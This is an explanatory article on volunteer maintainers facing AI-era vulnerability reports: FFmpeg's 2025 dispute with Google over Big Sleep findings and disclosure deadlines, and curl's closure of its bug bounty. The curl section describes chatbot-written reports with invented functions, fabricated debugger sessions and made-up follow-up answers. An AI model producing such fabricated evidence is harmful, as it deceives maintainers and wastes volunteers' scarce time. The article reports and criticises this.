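# Open-source maintainers and AI bug hunters: the FFmpeg dispute with Google and curl's complaints about AI reports

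## What happens after someone reports a security flaw to a volunteer project?

Open-source software is software that anyone may read, change and pass on in source code form. Companies build a great deal of it into their products, while its maintainers, the people who look after it, often work unpaid. They review changes, fix bugs, put out releases and respond to reports of vulnerabilities, which are bugs that an attacker could use to do harm. Responding to these reports changed in 2025 and 2026, when AI systems built on large language models (LLMs) could search code for vulnerabilities cheaply. Two well-known projects, FFmpeg and curl, complained publicly about the consequences. FFmpeg's developers objected that Google's AI was finding flaws in their code and leaving them to do the fixing. Daniel Stenberg, curl's lead developer, objected to false AI-written reports, and then found that true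 ones could be a burden too.

Both complaints concern a procedure that is older than the AI tools.

### The two projects

FFmpeg reads, converts and writes audio and video. Media players such as VLC and streaming services such as YouTube and Netflix depend on it. Volunteers write most of it. Version 9.0, released in 2026, contained more than 2,200 changes from over 160 contributors, according to Kempf's *FFmpeg 9.0*. Several of the busiest contributors do part of this work at two companies, FFlabs and VideoLabs, and the Sovereign Tech Fund, a public body, sponsored one piece of it. Otherwise the project relies on donations, whose uses include equipment, servers, meetings and bug fixing, according to FFmpeg's *Donations* page. The page separately lists one developer, Michael Niedermayer, for personal donations, and his entry reads "Releases, Security fixes".

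curl moves data to and from servers, and its library, libcurl, does the same job inside other programs. FFmpeg itself gained a network component based on libcurl in November 2026, according to OpenNET's *Выпуск мультимедиа-пакета FFmpeg 9.1* (2026), a Russian-language release notice. Stenberg founded curl, and the software company wolfSSL sells commercial support for it from a team that he leads.

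### One report, from suspicion to release

*From suspicion to published curl CVE* (Stenberg, 2025) describes how the curl team handled reports of security flaws in September 2025. A stranger might believe, for example, that a malicious server can make curl write past the end of a block of memory. The stranger reports this on HackerOne, a website for vulnerability reports, where only the reporter and curl's security team can see it. Someone on the team replies within an hour on average.

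The team then triages the report, deciding whether it is true, whether the bug is a vulnerability, and how serious it is. Several members usually take part. They run the reporter's code, ask questions and debate the report, which takes anything from hours to several days. Most reports are rejected at this stage. Some describe ordinary bugs, which the team moves to the public bug tracker. The boundary between a bug and a vulnerability is a matter of judgement. curl's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* lists many flaws that the project does not treat as vulnerabilities, including small memory leaks and most cases where a hostile server can only crash curl, since such a server can already cause trouble by stalling or sending enormous amounts of data.

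If the team confirms the flaw, it agrees on a severity with the reporter. curl uses four levels, which the team had applied for some time without properly documenting them. Stenberg then circulated a draft in *Severity levels* (2022). A LOW flaw is very hard or unlikely to trigger. A MEDIUM flaw is easier to trigger, but something else usually has to happen before it becomes serious. A HIGH flaw is serious in itself and not hard to exploit. A CRITICAL flaw lets a remote attacker take over a system in a common configuration, without a login or any action by the user. The team refuses to give numerical scores under CVSS, the industry's standard scoring system, because it considers CVSS broken.

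While settling the severity, the team and the reporter work out a first patch. In 2025 the developers posted patches for LOW and MEDIUM flaws in the public code repository without mentioning security, so that the fixes got some testing before release. They held back HIGH and CRITICAL fixes until about 48 hours before release. In 2026 curl began to handle LOW and MEDIUM flaws openly from the start. Someone then writes an advisory that names the affected versions and the changes that introduced and fixed the mistake. The team also assigns the flaw a CVE number, which identifies it in the public catalogue of known vulnerabilities; curl has the authority to issue its own. About a week before release the team warns the distributors of open-source operating systems. On release day it publishes everything, including the original report. The reporter could then claim a cash reward, which curl has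 since abolished.

Releases normally come every eight weeks, so a fix should wait no longer than that. Seven experienced maintainers ran this process. They had received almost 600 reports in a little over six years, an average of just under two a week. In 2025 they were receiving three or four a week, close to double that average.

The curl team had confirmed about eighty vulnerabilities in roughly five years, and only two rated higher than MEDIUM. The typical confirmed flaw in curl is therefore minor, but in 2025 it still needed an advisory, a CVE and a warning to distributors, as a serious flaw did.

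FFmpeg has fewer of these procedures, and outsiders fill some of the gaps. Google, which can also issue CVE numbers, assigned one to a memory flaw in FFmpeg's JPEG 2000 decoder (GCVE, *CVE-2025-9951*, 2025). In June 2026, Niedermayer proposed adding instructions to FFmpeg's security page on where to report CVE numbers to the project (*web/security*, 2026). The same page asks for an easy-to-use test case and refuses automated submissions. Until 2026 the project had no guideline for CVSS scores either. FFmpeg has since written one, which it justifies by saying that bug bounties, the programmes that pay for valid reports, base their rewards on these scores, so inconsistent scoring can lead to unfair payouts.

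The maintainer may also be the last to rate a flaw's severity. Anthropic's *ANT-2026-NGTJ413W* describes a flaw that the company's model Claude Mythos Preview found in one of FFmpeg's audio decoders. Claude and a security research firm both rated its severity as high, but the maintainer's rating is blank.

### Where the hours go

AI has made the first step, suspecting a flaw and writing it up, very easy. Valsorda (2026), who formerly led the security team of the Go programming language, used to tell new members that they owed every reporter a prompt answer, because the reporter brought rare insight and kept it confidential. *Vulnerability Reports Are Not Special Anymore* argues that this reasoning no longer holds, because maintainers and attackers can now run the same models. The hard part is knowing which suspicions are real, and a stranger with no record of trust cannot help much with that.

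The later steps have not become easier to the same degree. Bressers (2026), in *Dear Open Source Developers*, says that finding and fixing vulnerabilities both used to be hard, and now only fixing is. Much of the remaining effort comes from secrecy. A maintainer working on a secret fix cannot use the public repository, its automatic tests, or the usual volunteer reviewers, and has to remember who knows what about each open case. Bressers acknowledges that the case for handling flaws in public rests on speculation from experience. The description of the work that secrecy adds is better supported and matches curl's practice. Stenberg's team had to merge even its most serious fixes into public code shortly before release, because its entire test system works on public code.

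Automation also helps with fixing bugs. Kempf mentions that a bug-finding bot contributed nine accepted patches to FFmpeg 9.0. But someone had to decide whether to accept them, and a bad patch spreads to every product that includes FFmpeg.

### Google's ninety days

A reporter can also set a date. Project Zero is a Google team that looks for vulnerabilities in widely used software, including Google's own. It built the AI vulnerability finder Big Sleep with Google DeepMind. From 2021 until November 2026, and throughout the FFmpeg dispute, Project Zero followed a rule known as "90+30". Project Zero (2019) explains the rule in an FAQ that the team last revised in July 2025.

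Project Zero gives developers 90 days to get a fix to users, starting when it sends them a detailed technical description of the bug. If they meet the deadline, it waits another 30 days so that people can install the update, then publishes the details. Otherwise, it publishes on day 90. Developers who commit to shipping a fix within 14 days after the deadline may get a 14-day extension, but Project Zero still publishes the details by day 120. If developers decline to fix the bug, Project Zero opens the report to the public without a waiting period, marks it "WontFix" and adds its own assessment of their reasons. It reasons that a bug the developers don't consider worth patching doesn't need to be kept secret.

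For example, according to Project Zero's tracking page, the team reported a flaw in libheif, an open-source image library, on 28 April 2026. The developers fixed it on 18 May, before day 90, which was 27 July. The first row below shows this case, assuming the fix reached users the same day. The other rows show how the rule would have applied if the developers had been slower.

| Fix reaches users | Details become public |
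|---|---|
| 18 May (day 20) | 17 June |
| 20 July (day 83) | 19 August |
| 5 August (day 99), promised in advance | 26 August at the latest |
| No fix, and no promise of one by 10 August | 27 July |

In July 2025 the team began a trial of an earlier step, Reporting Transparency. Within about a week of reporting a flaw, Project Zero announces who received the report, which product it concerns, when it was sent and when the 90 days end. For libheif, the notice was due by about 5 May. Tim Willis, the head of Project Zero, wrote that the team would withhold technical details, demonstration code and anything else that would materially help someone find the flaw. Big Sleep also joined the trial.

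In the first week, Google Project Zero discloses that a report exists, as The Record's *Google Project Zero to publicly announce bugs within a week* correctly explained when the policy launched. Some press accounts blurred the difference between this and disclosing the vulnerability itself. TechSpot's *FFmpeg thanks Google for the bug reporting* said the policy obliges researchers to disclose vulnerabilities within a week of discovering them.

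The notice is meant to alert people downstream, whose products and distributions include the code and who must take up its fixes. A fix in a library protects nobody until a phone maker or an application ships it, and for libheif the tracking page still lists the first protected device as unknown. Willis conceded that the notices might bring "unwelcome noise and attention" to vendors that have nobody downstream, but judged this acceptable because such vendors were a minority. By this reasoning, the notices should be useful for a project like FFmpeg, which has a great many products downstream, though its volunteers still have to write the fixes.

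In *Google Project Zero Changes Its Disclosure Policy*, the security writer Bruce Schneier (2025) welcomed the pressure to patch but feared that the notices would cause needless panic because they give no severity. He also pointed out that Google gains when confidence in its competitors' products falls. Project Zero has continued the practice. It updated the tracking page on 3 November 2026, and its current *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* commits the team to keep publishing the notices.

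### Why Google sets deadlines, and how well they have worked

Project Zero supports disclosure deadlines partly because its researchers let vendors choose the date for over a decade, and many fixes took more than six months while some never came. The team also saw growing evidence that attackers find or buy many of the same flaws, which makes delay more harmful. After Project Zero introduced deadlines, one vendor responded 40% faster over seven years and another doubled the frequency of its security updates.

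As of 29 July 2025, the team had counted 2,131 issues with a 90-day deadline. It had published 95 of them without a patch, so 95.5% were fixed by the deadline, counting fixes made in the two-week grace period as on time. Since the grace period began in February 2015, developers had fixed 1,629 of 1,927 issues (about 85%) within 90 days and another 238 during the grace period.

The record is good, but it is weak evidence of how a volunteer project would cope with an AI bug hunter. Most of it comes from research done at human speed, and it includes some of the largest companies in the world. Of the 44 unfixed reports still within their deadline in early November 2026, 33 had gone to Apple. Larger organizations are not always faster, though. FreeType, an open-source font library, fixed each of the four reports listed for it in 2026 within four days, while five of the six overdue reports were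 about Google's own products. But four quick fixes do not show that a small team could keep up with a steady stream of reports.

In *Policy and Disclosure*, Silvanovich (2026) wrote on 13 November that Project Zero was now finding several vulnerabilities a week in software where it had once found a few a year. In the same post, the team replaced its 90+30 policy with "Full 90", under which it publishes the details 90 days after the report, whether or not the flaw is fixed, with no grace period. The limit falls to 60 days on 2 February 2027 and to 30 days on 3 January 2028. Silvanovich argues that LLMs help attackers find the same flaws sooner and work out an attack from a patch almost at once, so withholding details for 30 days after a fix no longer protects anyone.

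In 2025, Google's Project Zero still held that publishing a few unfixed flaws hardly helps attackers, partly because turning one of its reports into a working attack takes substantial skill and effort. If LLMs have made that work quick, publishing an unfixed flaw is more dangerous than it was. Silvanovich accepts some of this, and cites the risk to users as a reason for shortening the deadline in stages.

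To set that timetable, the team consulted the vendors to which it reports the most vulnerabilities. Volunteer projects have different schedules. An eight-week release cycle like curl's fits within 60 days, leaving four days for triage, but not within 30. A 30-day deadline would change little for LOW or MEDIUM flaws, which curl now discusses in public anyway. But if a HIGH flaw arrived just after a release, curl would have to put out an extra release or let Google publish the details first.

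## What did FFmpeg object to in Google's AI-found bug reports?

FFmpeg and Google had worked together on security for more than a decade before the dispute. Google's engineers fed FFmpeg large numbers of corrupted files to see what made it crash, a method called fuzzing. Niedermayer submitted the first fix on 24 January 2012. Two years and several dozen rounds of fuzzing later, Google (2014) reported that the work had led to more than a thousand fixes. Google's OSS-Fuzz service still fuzzes FFmpeg continuously. In 2025 FFmpeg also began receiving reports from Big Sleep.

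### From the first reports to the public quarrel

One of the first Big Sleep reports concerned SANM, a video format that the games company LucasArts used in the 1990s. FFmpeg's SANM decoder could write past the end of a block of memory. Niedermayer (2025) fixed the bug in *avcodec/sanm* on 28 July and credited Big Sleep. In early August, Google announced that Big Sleep had found about 20 vulnerabilities in open-source projects, including FFmpeg. Niedermayer fixed another bug found by Big Sleep that month, in the decoder for the EXR image format, so the reports were not limited to old game formats.

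Google reported a second flaw in the SANM decoder on 20 August. FFmpeg fixed it the next day, and Google published it as CVE-2025-59734 on 6 October.

The quarrel began more than three weeks later, on 31 October, when FFmpeg questioned on X whether very rich companies should use AI to look for flaws in "people's hobby code" and leave the repairs to volunteers. The project called the finding "CVE slop", according to It's FOSS's *FFmpeg Calls Google's AI Bug Reports "CVE Slop"*. When security researchers objected, it answered "just submit a patch", which PiunikaWeb quoted in early November. By 11 November Slashdot had picked up the story in *FFmpeg To Google* (2025), using a headline from the news site The New Stack in which FFmpeg tells Google to fund it or stop sending bugs.

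FFmpeg and its supporters complained that Google sent reports without patches or money, held volunteers to public deadlines, and issued CVEs for code that hardly anyone uses. FFmpeg also said that this pressure drove volunteers away. Much of the argument was based on CVE-2025-59734, which the press described badly.

### The bug in the game-video decoder

CVE-2025-59734 is a use-after-free bug, which means the program keeps using a block of memory after releasing it, when the block may already hold something else. FFmpeg's decoder kept a copy of a video frame to show again later. A malformed file could make the decoder release the memory holding that copy while still reading from it, and then write a few bytes into the released block. Errors like this often only crash the program, but sometimes an attacker can use the damage to take control of it.

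Few people need the decoder. In 2016, a user named Dan Loewenherz reported in *LucasArts SANM/SMUSH video fails to decode* that FFmpeg could not play one variant of the format, and his report stayed open until 2025. But an attacker can supply the file, so the victim doesn't need to own a LucasArts game. According to Google's description in the CVE Program's *CVE-2025-59734* (2025), merely checking whether a file has this format is enough to trigger the bug. A website that runs FFmpeg on user uploads could therefore trigger it even if nobody chose to play the video.

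This holds only if the decoder is switched on. In *FFmpeg dealing with a security researcher*, a thread on the programmers' forum Hacker News, one commenter said that FFmpeg leaves such old game formats out by default. But another, IshKebab, checked Ubuntu's copy and found SANM in its list of formats. A third pointed to FORCEDENTRY, an attack by the spyware company NSO on Apple's iMessage, which used an image format that almost nobody sent in messages. The sceptics in the thread asked for one documented case of criminals attacking people through FFmpeg's libraries. A former hosting company employee remembered such break-ins but had no written account of them. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, noted no known exploitation of CVE-2025-59734 and judged that attackers could not automate it, but rated the impact of a successful attack as total.

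The bug in the LucasArts decoder was obscure but not harmless. It was probably not urgent, though, because the faulty code was fixed before it reached a finished release. Debian's *CVE-2025-59734* traces the code to a change that FFmpeg made while developing version 8.0, and the fix to another change before 8.0 was finished. Debian, which distributes FFmpeg as part of its operating system, therefore lists its packages as never affected. This fits FFmpeg's own records, which show that Manuel Lauss took over the decoder in March 2025 and submitted the patches that added stored frames that same month. The faulty code was about five months old, although TechSpot placed the flaw deep in a "decades-old codebase".

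In its record, however, Google lists version 7.1.1 as affected and advises users to upgrade to 8.0. Debian's account is more convincing because it names the changes that introduced and removed the flaw. If Debian is right, only people who had built FFmpeg from its development code between March and August were at risk.

The broader claim in Google's record spread to other vulnerability trackers. OSV, a vulnerability database, converted Google's version range automatically, and its *CVE-2025-59734* (2025) now marks versions as old as 0.8 as affected. Ubuntu's *CVE-2025-59734* (2025) gives "changes too intrusive" as the reason for not patching several older releases, one of them from 2016. Red Hat's ticket, *CVE-2025-59734 FFmpeg* (2025), is rated high and depends on nine other tickets. Red Hat's public description, *CVE-2025-59734*, expands SANM as "Scaleable Adaptive Network Management",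 which has nothing to do with video.

### Medium impact or 8.7 out of 10?

Press reports described the bug as a "medium impact" issue, but Google's CVE record scores it 8.7 out of 10, which counts as high. The "medium" rating may also come from Google, whose bug tracker gave the flaw a severity of S2, the middle of five levels.

The score of 8.7 depends on debatable assumptions. Google assumed that an attacker could read and alter data, on the affected system and beyond it, but could not make anything unavailable, whereas Red Hat considers a crash the main threat. Google also assumed that the attack would be hard to carry out and that the attacker would be on a neighbouring network. The neighbouring network is a poor fit for a malicious video file, since anyone can send one over the internet. The score also doesn't reflect how many people run the faulty code. If no finished release contained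 it, 8.7 is a very poor measure of the danger to ordinary users.

### Twenty frames of Rebel Assault II

It's FOSS and TechSpot reported that the bug affected only the first 10 to 20 frames of *Rebel Assault II*, a game from 1995. The New Stack reported the same, in a sentence that a commenter quoted on the forum blendit.bsd.cafe. One reader concluded that only people watching that scene with a special build of FFmpeg had ever been vulnerable.

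The frames belong to a different patch, which FFmpeg posted on 30 October and merged on 4 November. The decoder's change history, reproduced in remotebranch.eu's *Commit graph*, shows that Lauss added support for a processing step that slightly blurs the edge of an opening-aperture effect. The game uses this step in only 10 to 20 frames, and in March Lauss had set the decoder to ignore it. The November patch therefore improved playback, and it came more than ten weeks after FFmpeg had fixed CVE-2025-59734.

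The flaw was in code that any suitably malformed file could reach. The mistake made Google look sillier than it was, because a flaw confined to twenty frames of one game would hardly deserve a CVE.

### "Just submit a patch"

Google's report was usable and came with test files. Lauss (2025), in *avcodec/sanm*, and Niedermayer name three of those files in their fixes. "CVE slop" is therefore misleading if it suggests a false report like those curl's maintainers were receiving. However, Google left the repair to FFmpeg.

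That repair took an evening. Niedermayer (2025) posted a first version in *ff-tmp-sanm-unhack* on 21 August. Lauss rewrote one of its three parts and added stricter checks, and Niedermayer merged the result less than four hours after the first posting. It changed one file, adding 34 lines and removing 35. This would have been trivial work for a company of Google's size, which is a fair point in FFmpeg's favour.

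Even if Google had sent a patch, FFmpeg's maintainers would still have had to spend time reviewing it. In a Hacker News discussion, a commenter called derf_, who had received many patches for multimedia libraries from security researchers, said that they often need rewriting. Someone who knows the code still has to check whether the patch fixes the problem or only hides it, and whether it breaks anything else.

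Two recent security fixes to the SANM decoder had broken playback of some videos. In August, Niedermayer added two safety checks after OSS-Fuzz found crashes. Lauss later removed one because it broke videos from the first *Rebel Assault*, and loosened the other because it damaged videos from *Mysteries of the Sith*, another LucasArts game. Niedermayer is one of FFmpeg's most experienced developers, so an outsider or an AI model could make the same kind of mistake.

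### Who pays?

Mark Atwood, an open-source policy expert, supported FFmpeg on the question of money. Atwood described repeatedly having to tell managers at Amazon that FFmpeg's developers "are not a vendor", according to a Hacker News comment quoting The New Stack. Amazon had no contract with them and no leverage over them, and one of its vice-presidents had refused to help fund them. Yet Atwood warned that they could end three major product lines with a single email. This overstates the developers' power. They could withhold future work, but FFmpeg's licence lets companies keep using every version already published, as a commenter on Diggita pointed out.

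Google's defenders replied that it already does more for open source than almost any other organisation. One unnamed defender, quoted in the Diggita discussion, warned that such quarrels would put sponsors off. Others regarded the bug-finding itself as the contribution. A Hacker News commenter, bawolff, guessed that hiring people skilled enough to find this bug would cost hundreds of thousands of dollars. That may once have been a fair estimate, but the cost of producing a report is a poor guide to its value to a project that cannot keep up with repairs.

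FFmpeg may already have been receiving some money from Google. A commenter on blendit.bsd.cafe wrote that the project already collected the maximum of three bounties a month from Google, and urged Google to pay for more. General support for open source does not address FFmpeg's complaint, because it does not pay the people who receive the reports.

### The public clock

Under Google's 90-day rule, the deadline for CVE-2025-59734 would have been 18 November. FFmpeg fixed the bug almost three months before then, so the deadline did no visible harm in this case. The complaint makes more sense for a series of reports. PiunikaWeb described volunteers working under public scrutiny as Google's tracker listed one FFmpeg flaw after another, most of them of low or medium severity. Orygin, a Hacker News commenter, argued that a publication date is effectively a demand, because no project wants to leave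 known vulnerabilities open, and that Google could have spread out its reports.

Big Sleep, Google's new AI tool, may not have been the main source of the load. Between late July and late August 2025, FFmpeg fixed two flaws in its SANM decoder that Big Sleep had reported and four that OSS-Fuzz, Google's older testing service, had found, though one decoder is a small sample.

Defenders of the deadline repeated Project Zero's point that attackers can find the same bugs. Dan Lorenc of the software security company Chainguard argued that publishing information about vulnerabilities serves the public, TechSpot reported. NobodyNada, another Hacker News commenter, said that a user who knows about the flaw can turn off a decoder they will never need, without asking FFmpeg to do anything. An early warning helps users much less if their copy of FFmpeg is inside a television or phone app and they cannot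 change how it was built. Google's early notices also leave out the technical details, so users may have to wait for the full report to learn which decoder to disable.

### CVEs and the people who leave

Several defenders asked why FFmpeg did not ignore reports about code that nobody uses. Its public bug tracker already contained years-old reports of crashes and memory errors. One commenter suggested telling users that hobby decoders are unsafe for files from strangers and that fixes may miss the 90-day deadline.

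A CVE makes a bug harder to ignore. A Slashdot commenter who works for a large software company said its security office audits every product several times a year. If an audit finds an open CVE in any component, the product team has between a few days and about half a year to deal with it, depending on the severity. According to a Hacker News commenter, companies' automatic scanners then block software that contains FFmpeg, and frustrated engineers press the volunteers for a fix. These are anecdotes, but they explain how a CVE for an obscure decoder can create work even if nobody attacks it. The accuracy of the record also matters, because a scanner that relies on Google's version range will flag copies of FFmpeg that are unaffected according to Debian's evidence.

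A commenter on Hacker News quoted a message from around New Year 2026 that praised a researcher for reporting an FFmpeg bug three days after the faulty code was added, before any release contained it and without a dramatic CVE notice. According to Debian's evidence, CVE-2025-59734 was also a bug in unreleased code, and Google found it in time to keep it out of version 8.0. That report was very useful, but the CVE, which followed more than six weeks after the fix, is much harder to justify.

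FFmpeg's claim about losing volunteers is the hardest to check, partly because people who have left are the least likely to join an argument about it. The project said that pressure over security had led one of its most brilliant engineers to leave, and PiunikaWeb repeated this without naming the engineer. Observers also pointed to Nick Wellnhofer, who was stepping down as maintainer of another library, libxml2. Lauss, whose code contained the disputed flaw, did not leave, though one developer staying does not refute the claim. On 9 October, three days after Google published the CVE, FFmpeg accepted more than thirty of Lauss's changes to the decoder, some of which added safety checks.

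### What changed afterwards

Google had partly answered the demand for patches before the dispute became public. On 6 October 2025, the day it published CVE-2025-59734, Google DeepMind (2025) announced CodeMender, an AI agent that traces a vulnerability to its cause and writes a fix. A second model compares the old and new code to check for anything the change might break. Google later connected CodeMender to OSS-Fuzz, and its *From finding to fixing* acknowledges that finding more vulnerabilities increases the burden on maintainers. OSS-Fuzz tests FFmpeg, so the project could receive such patches. Lauss had to undo or loosen two safety checks, which suggests that FFmpeg's developers will still need to test the patches on real videos.

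FFmpeg evidently had no objection to AI finding bugs in its code, even very old code. In April 2026 it publicly thanked another AI company, Anthropic, whose Claude Mythos Preview had found a 16-year-old bug in a line of FFmpeg code that automated testing tools had run five million times without exposing the problem. FFmpeg's account said that many companies talk about support, and that in Anthropic's case "there are real patches they sent", according to MalwareTips' *FFmpeg thanks Anthropic's Claude Mythos for real 16-year bug fix*. Anthropic announced the work as part of Project Glasswing, for which it promised $100 million in computing credits and donations to open-source security. Google is one of the project's partners. Anthropic later sent FFmpeg more findings, which outside security firms checked first, so the maintainers had less triage to do.

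Meanwhile, finding bugs became cheap. In June 2026, the security company depthfirst produced 21 findings in FFmpeg for about $1,000, or less than $50 each. At that price, FFmpeg can expect reports from many organisations besides Google, including some that will not send patches.

FFmpeg has also had money from elsewhere. India's FLOSS/fund gave it $100,000, in addition to the Sovereign Tech Fund's sponsorship.

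## Why did curl stop paying for vulnerability reports?

FFmpeg's developers argued with Google about who should fix real bugs. In 2024 and 2025, curl's maintainers were instead dealing with strangers who used chatbots to report vulnerabilities that did not exist, often hoping for a reward. Stenberg calls such false or worthless reports "AI slop". They had practically stopped by April 2026, when he headed a passage of *High-Quality Chaos* (2026) "No more AI slop". curl had already closed its bug bounty by then.

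### What the bounty paid for

curl started the programme on HackerOne in April 2019. By autumn 2024 a LOW flaw earned its finder roughly $500, a MEDIUM one $2,500 and a HIGH one almost $5,000, according to Stenberg's *curl bug-bounty stats*. A CRITICAL flaw could earn up to $10,000, though nobody had found one. Most of this cost curl nothing. An outside programme, the Internet Bug Bounty, had taken over the payments, and curl itself received 20% of the money for each bounty. Over its whole life the programme paid $101,020 for 87 vulnerabilities, or about $1,160 each.

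About two thirds of the reports described neither a vulnerability nor an ordinary bug. Some people ran automated scanners on curl's website and reported public information as exposed. The team usually dismissed such reports within minutes.

Stenberg first complained about AI in January 2024, in *The I in LLM stands for intelligence*, because well-written nonsense takes longer to dismiss. One user had claimed to have discovered, with help from Google's Bard chatbot, that the fix for a serious flaw had leaked before its announcement. That report was easy to close. Another user, writing in good English, reported a memory error in curl's WebSocket code and proposed a fix. Stenberg read the code three times in 19 minutes without finding the error. He asked where it was, received a series of invented answers, and closed the report that afternoon.

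### A report in which nothing was real

One of Stenberg's favourite examples reached HackerOne on 4 May 2025. *HTTP/3 Stream Dependency Cycle Exploit* (evilginx, 2025) described an attack through HTTP/3, a recent version of the protocol that carries web pages. An HTTP/3 connection can carry many streams of data at once. A malicious server could supposedly make curl corrupt its own memory by sending it a circular dependency, in which stream 3 depended on stream 7 and stream 7 on stream 3. The attacker could then crash curl or perhaps take control of it.

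The write-up included code for the malicious server, a script to start it, and a session in GDB, a tool for inspecting a program as it runs. In that session, curl crashed in the function `ngtcp2_http3_handle_priority_frame`, and one of the processor's registers contained the code for the letter A repeated eight times. The server sends long runs of that letter, so a reader would conclude that the attacker's data had overwritten curl's memory.

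According to Stenberg's slides for an October 2026 talk, *High volume AI vulnerability reports*, the function does not exist, the crash does not happen, and the GDB session and register contents were made up. He admitted at FOSDEM, an open-source conference in Brussels, that he had wasted far too much time on the report (Brockmeier, 2026, *Open source security in spite of AI*).

Confirming that the function is missing takes more than a search of curl's own code. Its name begins with "ngtcp2", the name of a real library that curl can use for HTTP/3, so a maintainer would also have to search that library. To test the crash, the maintainer has to build the malicious server and run it. If nothing happens, the maintainer has to consider whether they set up the test wrongly.

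A reporter only has to ask a chatbot for a security problem and, as Stenberg put it, tell it to make the problem sound really horrible. Asking such a reporter for details seldom helps, because the chatbot may also write the reply, apologizing and making up something new. The team also cannot reject every report that reads like AI, because some honest reporters use AI to write in a foreign language, which Stenberg does not object to.

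Curl's developers spent hours on the HTTP/3 report and found nothing to fix, whereas FFmpeg's developers could at least reproduce and fix the bug they called "CVE slop".

### From one in seven to fewer than one in twenty

Stenberg wrote in *Death by a thousand slops* in July 2025 that three or four of the security team's seven members dealt with each report, each spending 30 minutes to three hours on it. That is 1.5 to 12 person-hours per report. He worked on curl full time, but some of the others might have only three hours a week for the project.

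The confirmed rate, the share of reports the team accepts as real vulnerabilities, stayed near 15% until 2025, when it fell below 5%. The last column shows how many reports the team had to read to find one vulnerability.

| Period | Reports | Confirmed | Reports per vulnerability |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2019 to January 2024 | 415 | 64 (15.4%) | 6.5 |
| January to autumn 2024 | 62 | 9 (14.5%) | 7 |
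| 2025 | 181 | below 5% | more than 20 |

At a 5% confirmation rate, the team rejects 19 reports for every one it confirms. By Stenberg's estimate of the time per report, those 19 take between 29 and 228 person-hours. The higher figure is unrealistic because not every report occupied four people for three hours, and some rejected reports described ordinary bugs worth fixing. But even 29 hours is most of a working week and costs far more than a typical reward.

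Obvious AI slop explains only part of the fall in the confirmed rate. By July 2025, it made up about 20% of the year's reports, while real vulnerabilities made up about 5%. Without the slop, the confirmed rate would still have been only about 6%. Stenberg complained of "human slop" as well, bad reports that he could not attribute to AI, though he suspected that AI had misled many of the people who sent them. He also suggested that researchers might have found the easiest flaws in the programme's first five years. The totals fit this explanation, since slop alone would not reduce the number of real vulnerabilities. At the old rate, the 86 reports of 2024 would have contained about 13 vulnerabilities, but the 181 reports of 2025 contained at most nine.

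Some reporters described curl's behaviour correctly but misjudged the danger. Late in 2025, many of them reported "CRLF injections", in which someone inserts extra line breaks into the data that curl sends. In these cases, only the user running curl could insert the line breaks. The team eventually added an explanation to its documentation, according to Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] January 2, 2026*.

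Curl still received nine reports during Christmas week, and the team confirmed one. Around then, Stenberg complained in *[Daniel's week] December 27, 2025* about a 736-line report that he said could have fit into 20 lines. In January, seven reports arrived within 16 hours. Several described real bugs, but none described a vulnerability. By 16 January, the year's total had reached 20. ITPro's *A torrent of AI slop submissions* (2026) stated that none of the 20 revealed a vulnerability, but in *[Daniel's week] January 16, 2026* Stenberg said this only of the seven.

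### Declarations, bans and ridicule

HackerOne lowers a user's reputation when a project rejects their report as invalid. This may worry an established researcher, but a newcomer can open another account.

In May 2025 Stenberg announced two stricter rules in an angry post, which the programmer Willison (2025) reproduced on his blog. Everyone who reported a vulnerability now had to say whether they had used AI, and those who had could expect questions to test their understanding. curl would also immediately ban anyone who submitted AI slop. The first rule depended on reporters being honest, and Stenberg said at FOSDEM that it worked for three or four reports before people stopped admitting to using AI. The bans had the same weakness as the reputation system, because a banned user could return under a new name the next day.

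Stenberg also tried public shaming. He mocked bad reports on Mastodon, a social network, and kept a public list of them, which had 21 entries by July 2025. This helped somewhat. One reporter told him the shaming had ruined their professional life. He thought this was exaggerated, since he knew only an alias, but conceded that such a person might be a teenager who had made a single mistake. He still defended ridicule as a way to teach people never to report a bug they do not understand and cannot reproduce. But many of the reporters sincerely believed they were helping, and a newcomer who trusts a chatbot's answer has no reason to think the mockery of earlier reporters applies to them.

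Several people suggested charging a small fee for each report and refunding it if the report was good. Stenberg decided against this because international payments and refunds would create more work, and because the fee would keep out some people who had found real flaws.

### The same tools in skilled hands

When Stenberg announced the May rules, he wrote that curl had not received a single valid security report made with AI help. The first came on 11 August 2025, when Google's Big Sleep team reported a flaw that became CVE-2025-9086. In September a researcher named Joshua Rogers reported a mistake in curl's support for krb5-ftp, a way of logging in to file servers. The mistake would have become a CVE if another fault had not kept the code from working at all. curl removed the feature.

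Rogers then sent more than two hundred more suspected problems, found mostly with ZeroPath, an AI code analyser. Stenberg wrote in *A new breed of analyzers* (2025) that he and another maintainer, Stefan Eissing, worked through them in a couple of days and merged about 50 fixes. More lists followed from Rogers and from Stanislav Fort of the security company Aisle. By mid-October the team had checked 809 suspected problems and fixed roughly 120 of them (about 15%), according to *[Daniel's week] October 17, 2025*.

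One of the bugs was a memory leak that had been in the code for over a decade. Another was in curl's handling of TFTP, a simple file transfer protocol. curl did not check that every packet came from the same server, so someone else on the network could have inserted their own data. Conventional analysers need a working build, and nobody can build curl with every possible combination of options. The AI tools read all of the source code without building it. They also compared the code with its comments and the protocol rules, and flagged mismatches.

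Stenberg was delighted with the lists, though only about one suspicion in seven led to a fix. Few of the others were completely made up, and many were minor points that the team judged not worth changing. Elektroniktidningen's *cURL removes bug bounties* reported that Rogers also checked and added to the AI's analysis before sending anything. Two maintainers could therefore get through a couple of hundred of his suspicions in days, while one false security report could take an afternoon.

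Good and bad uses of AI continued at the same time. In one week of December 2025, two of the six reports on HackerOne were clearly slop, while AI tools had found all three vulnerabilities that curl was preparing to announce, according to *[Daniel's week] December 13, 2025*.

### Ending the rewards

Stenberg proposed closing curl's bug bounty on 14 January 2026, and it ended on 31 January. In *The end of the curl bug-bounty* (2026), he blamed AI slop, worsening human reports, and reporters who argued at length that their finding was critical but rarely offered a fix. FFmpeg had a similar complaint about reports without patches. The curl project wrote in its new notice that a bounty creates "too strong incentives to find and make up 'problems' in bad faith" (quoted in TechRadar's *Curl will stop bug bounties program due to avalanche of AI slop*). It also moved from HackerOne to GitHub's private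 reporting system, partly to make the change obvious.

Critics thought curl was treating a symptom. heise online's *curl* reports that when one Mastodon user told Stenberg that ending payments would not stop the slop, he replied that nothing could, but that removing a strong incentive might slow it down. Michiel Prins, a co-founder of HackerOne, told The Stack that projects had other ways to limit AI-generated reports, though he accepted that open-source projects might find these harder to use.

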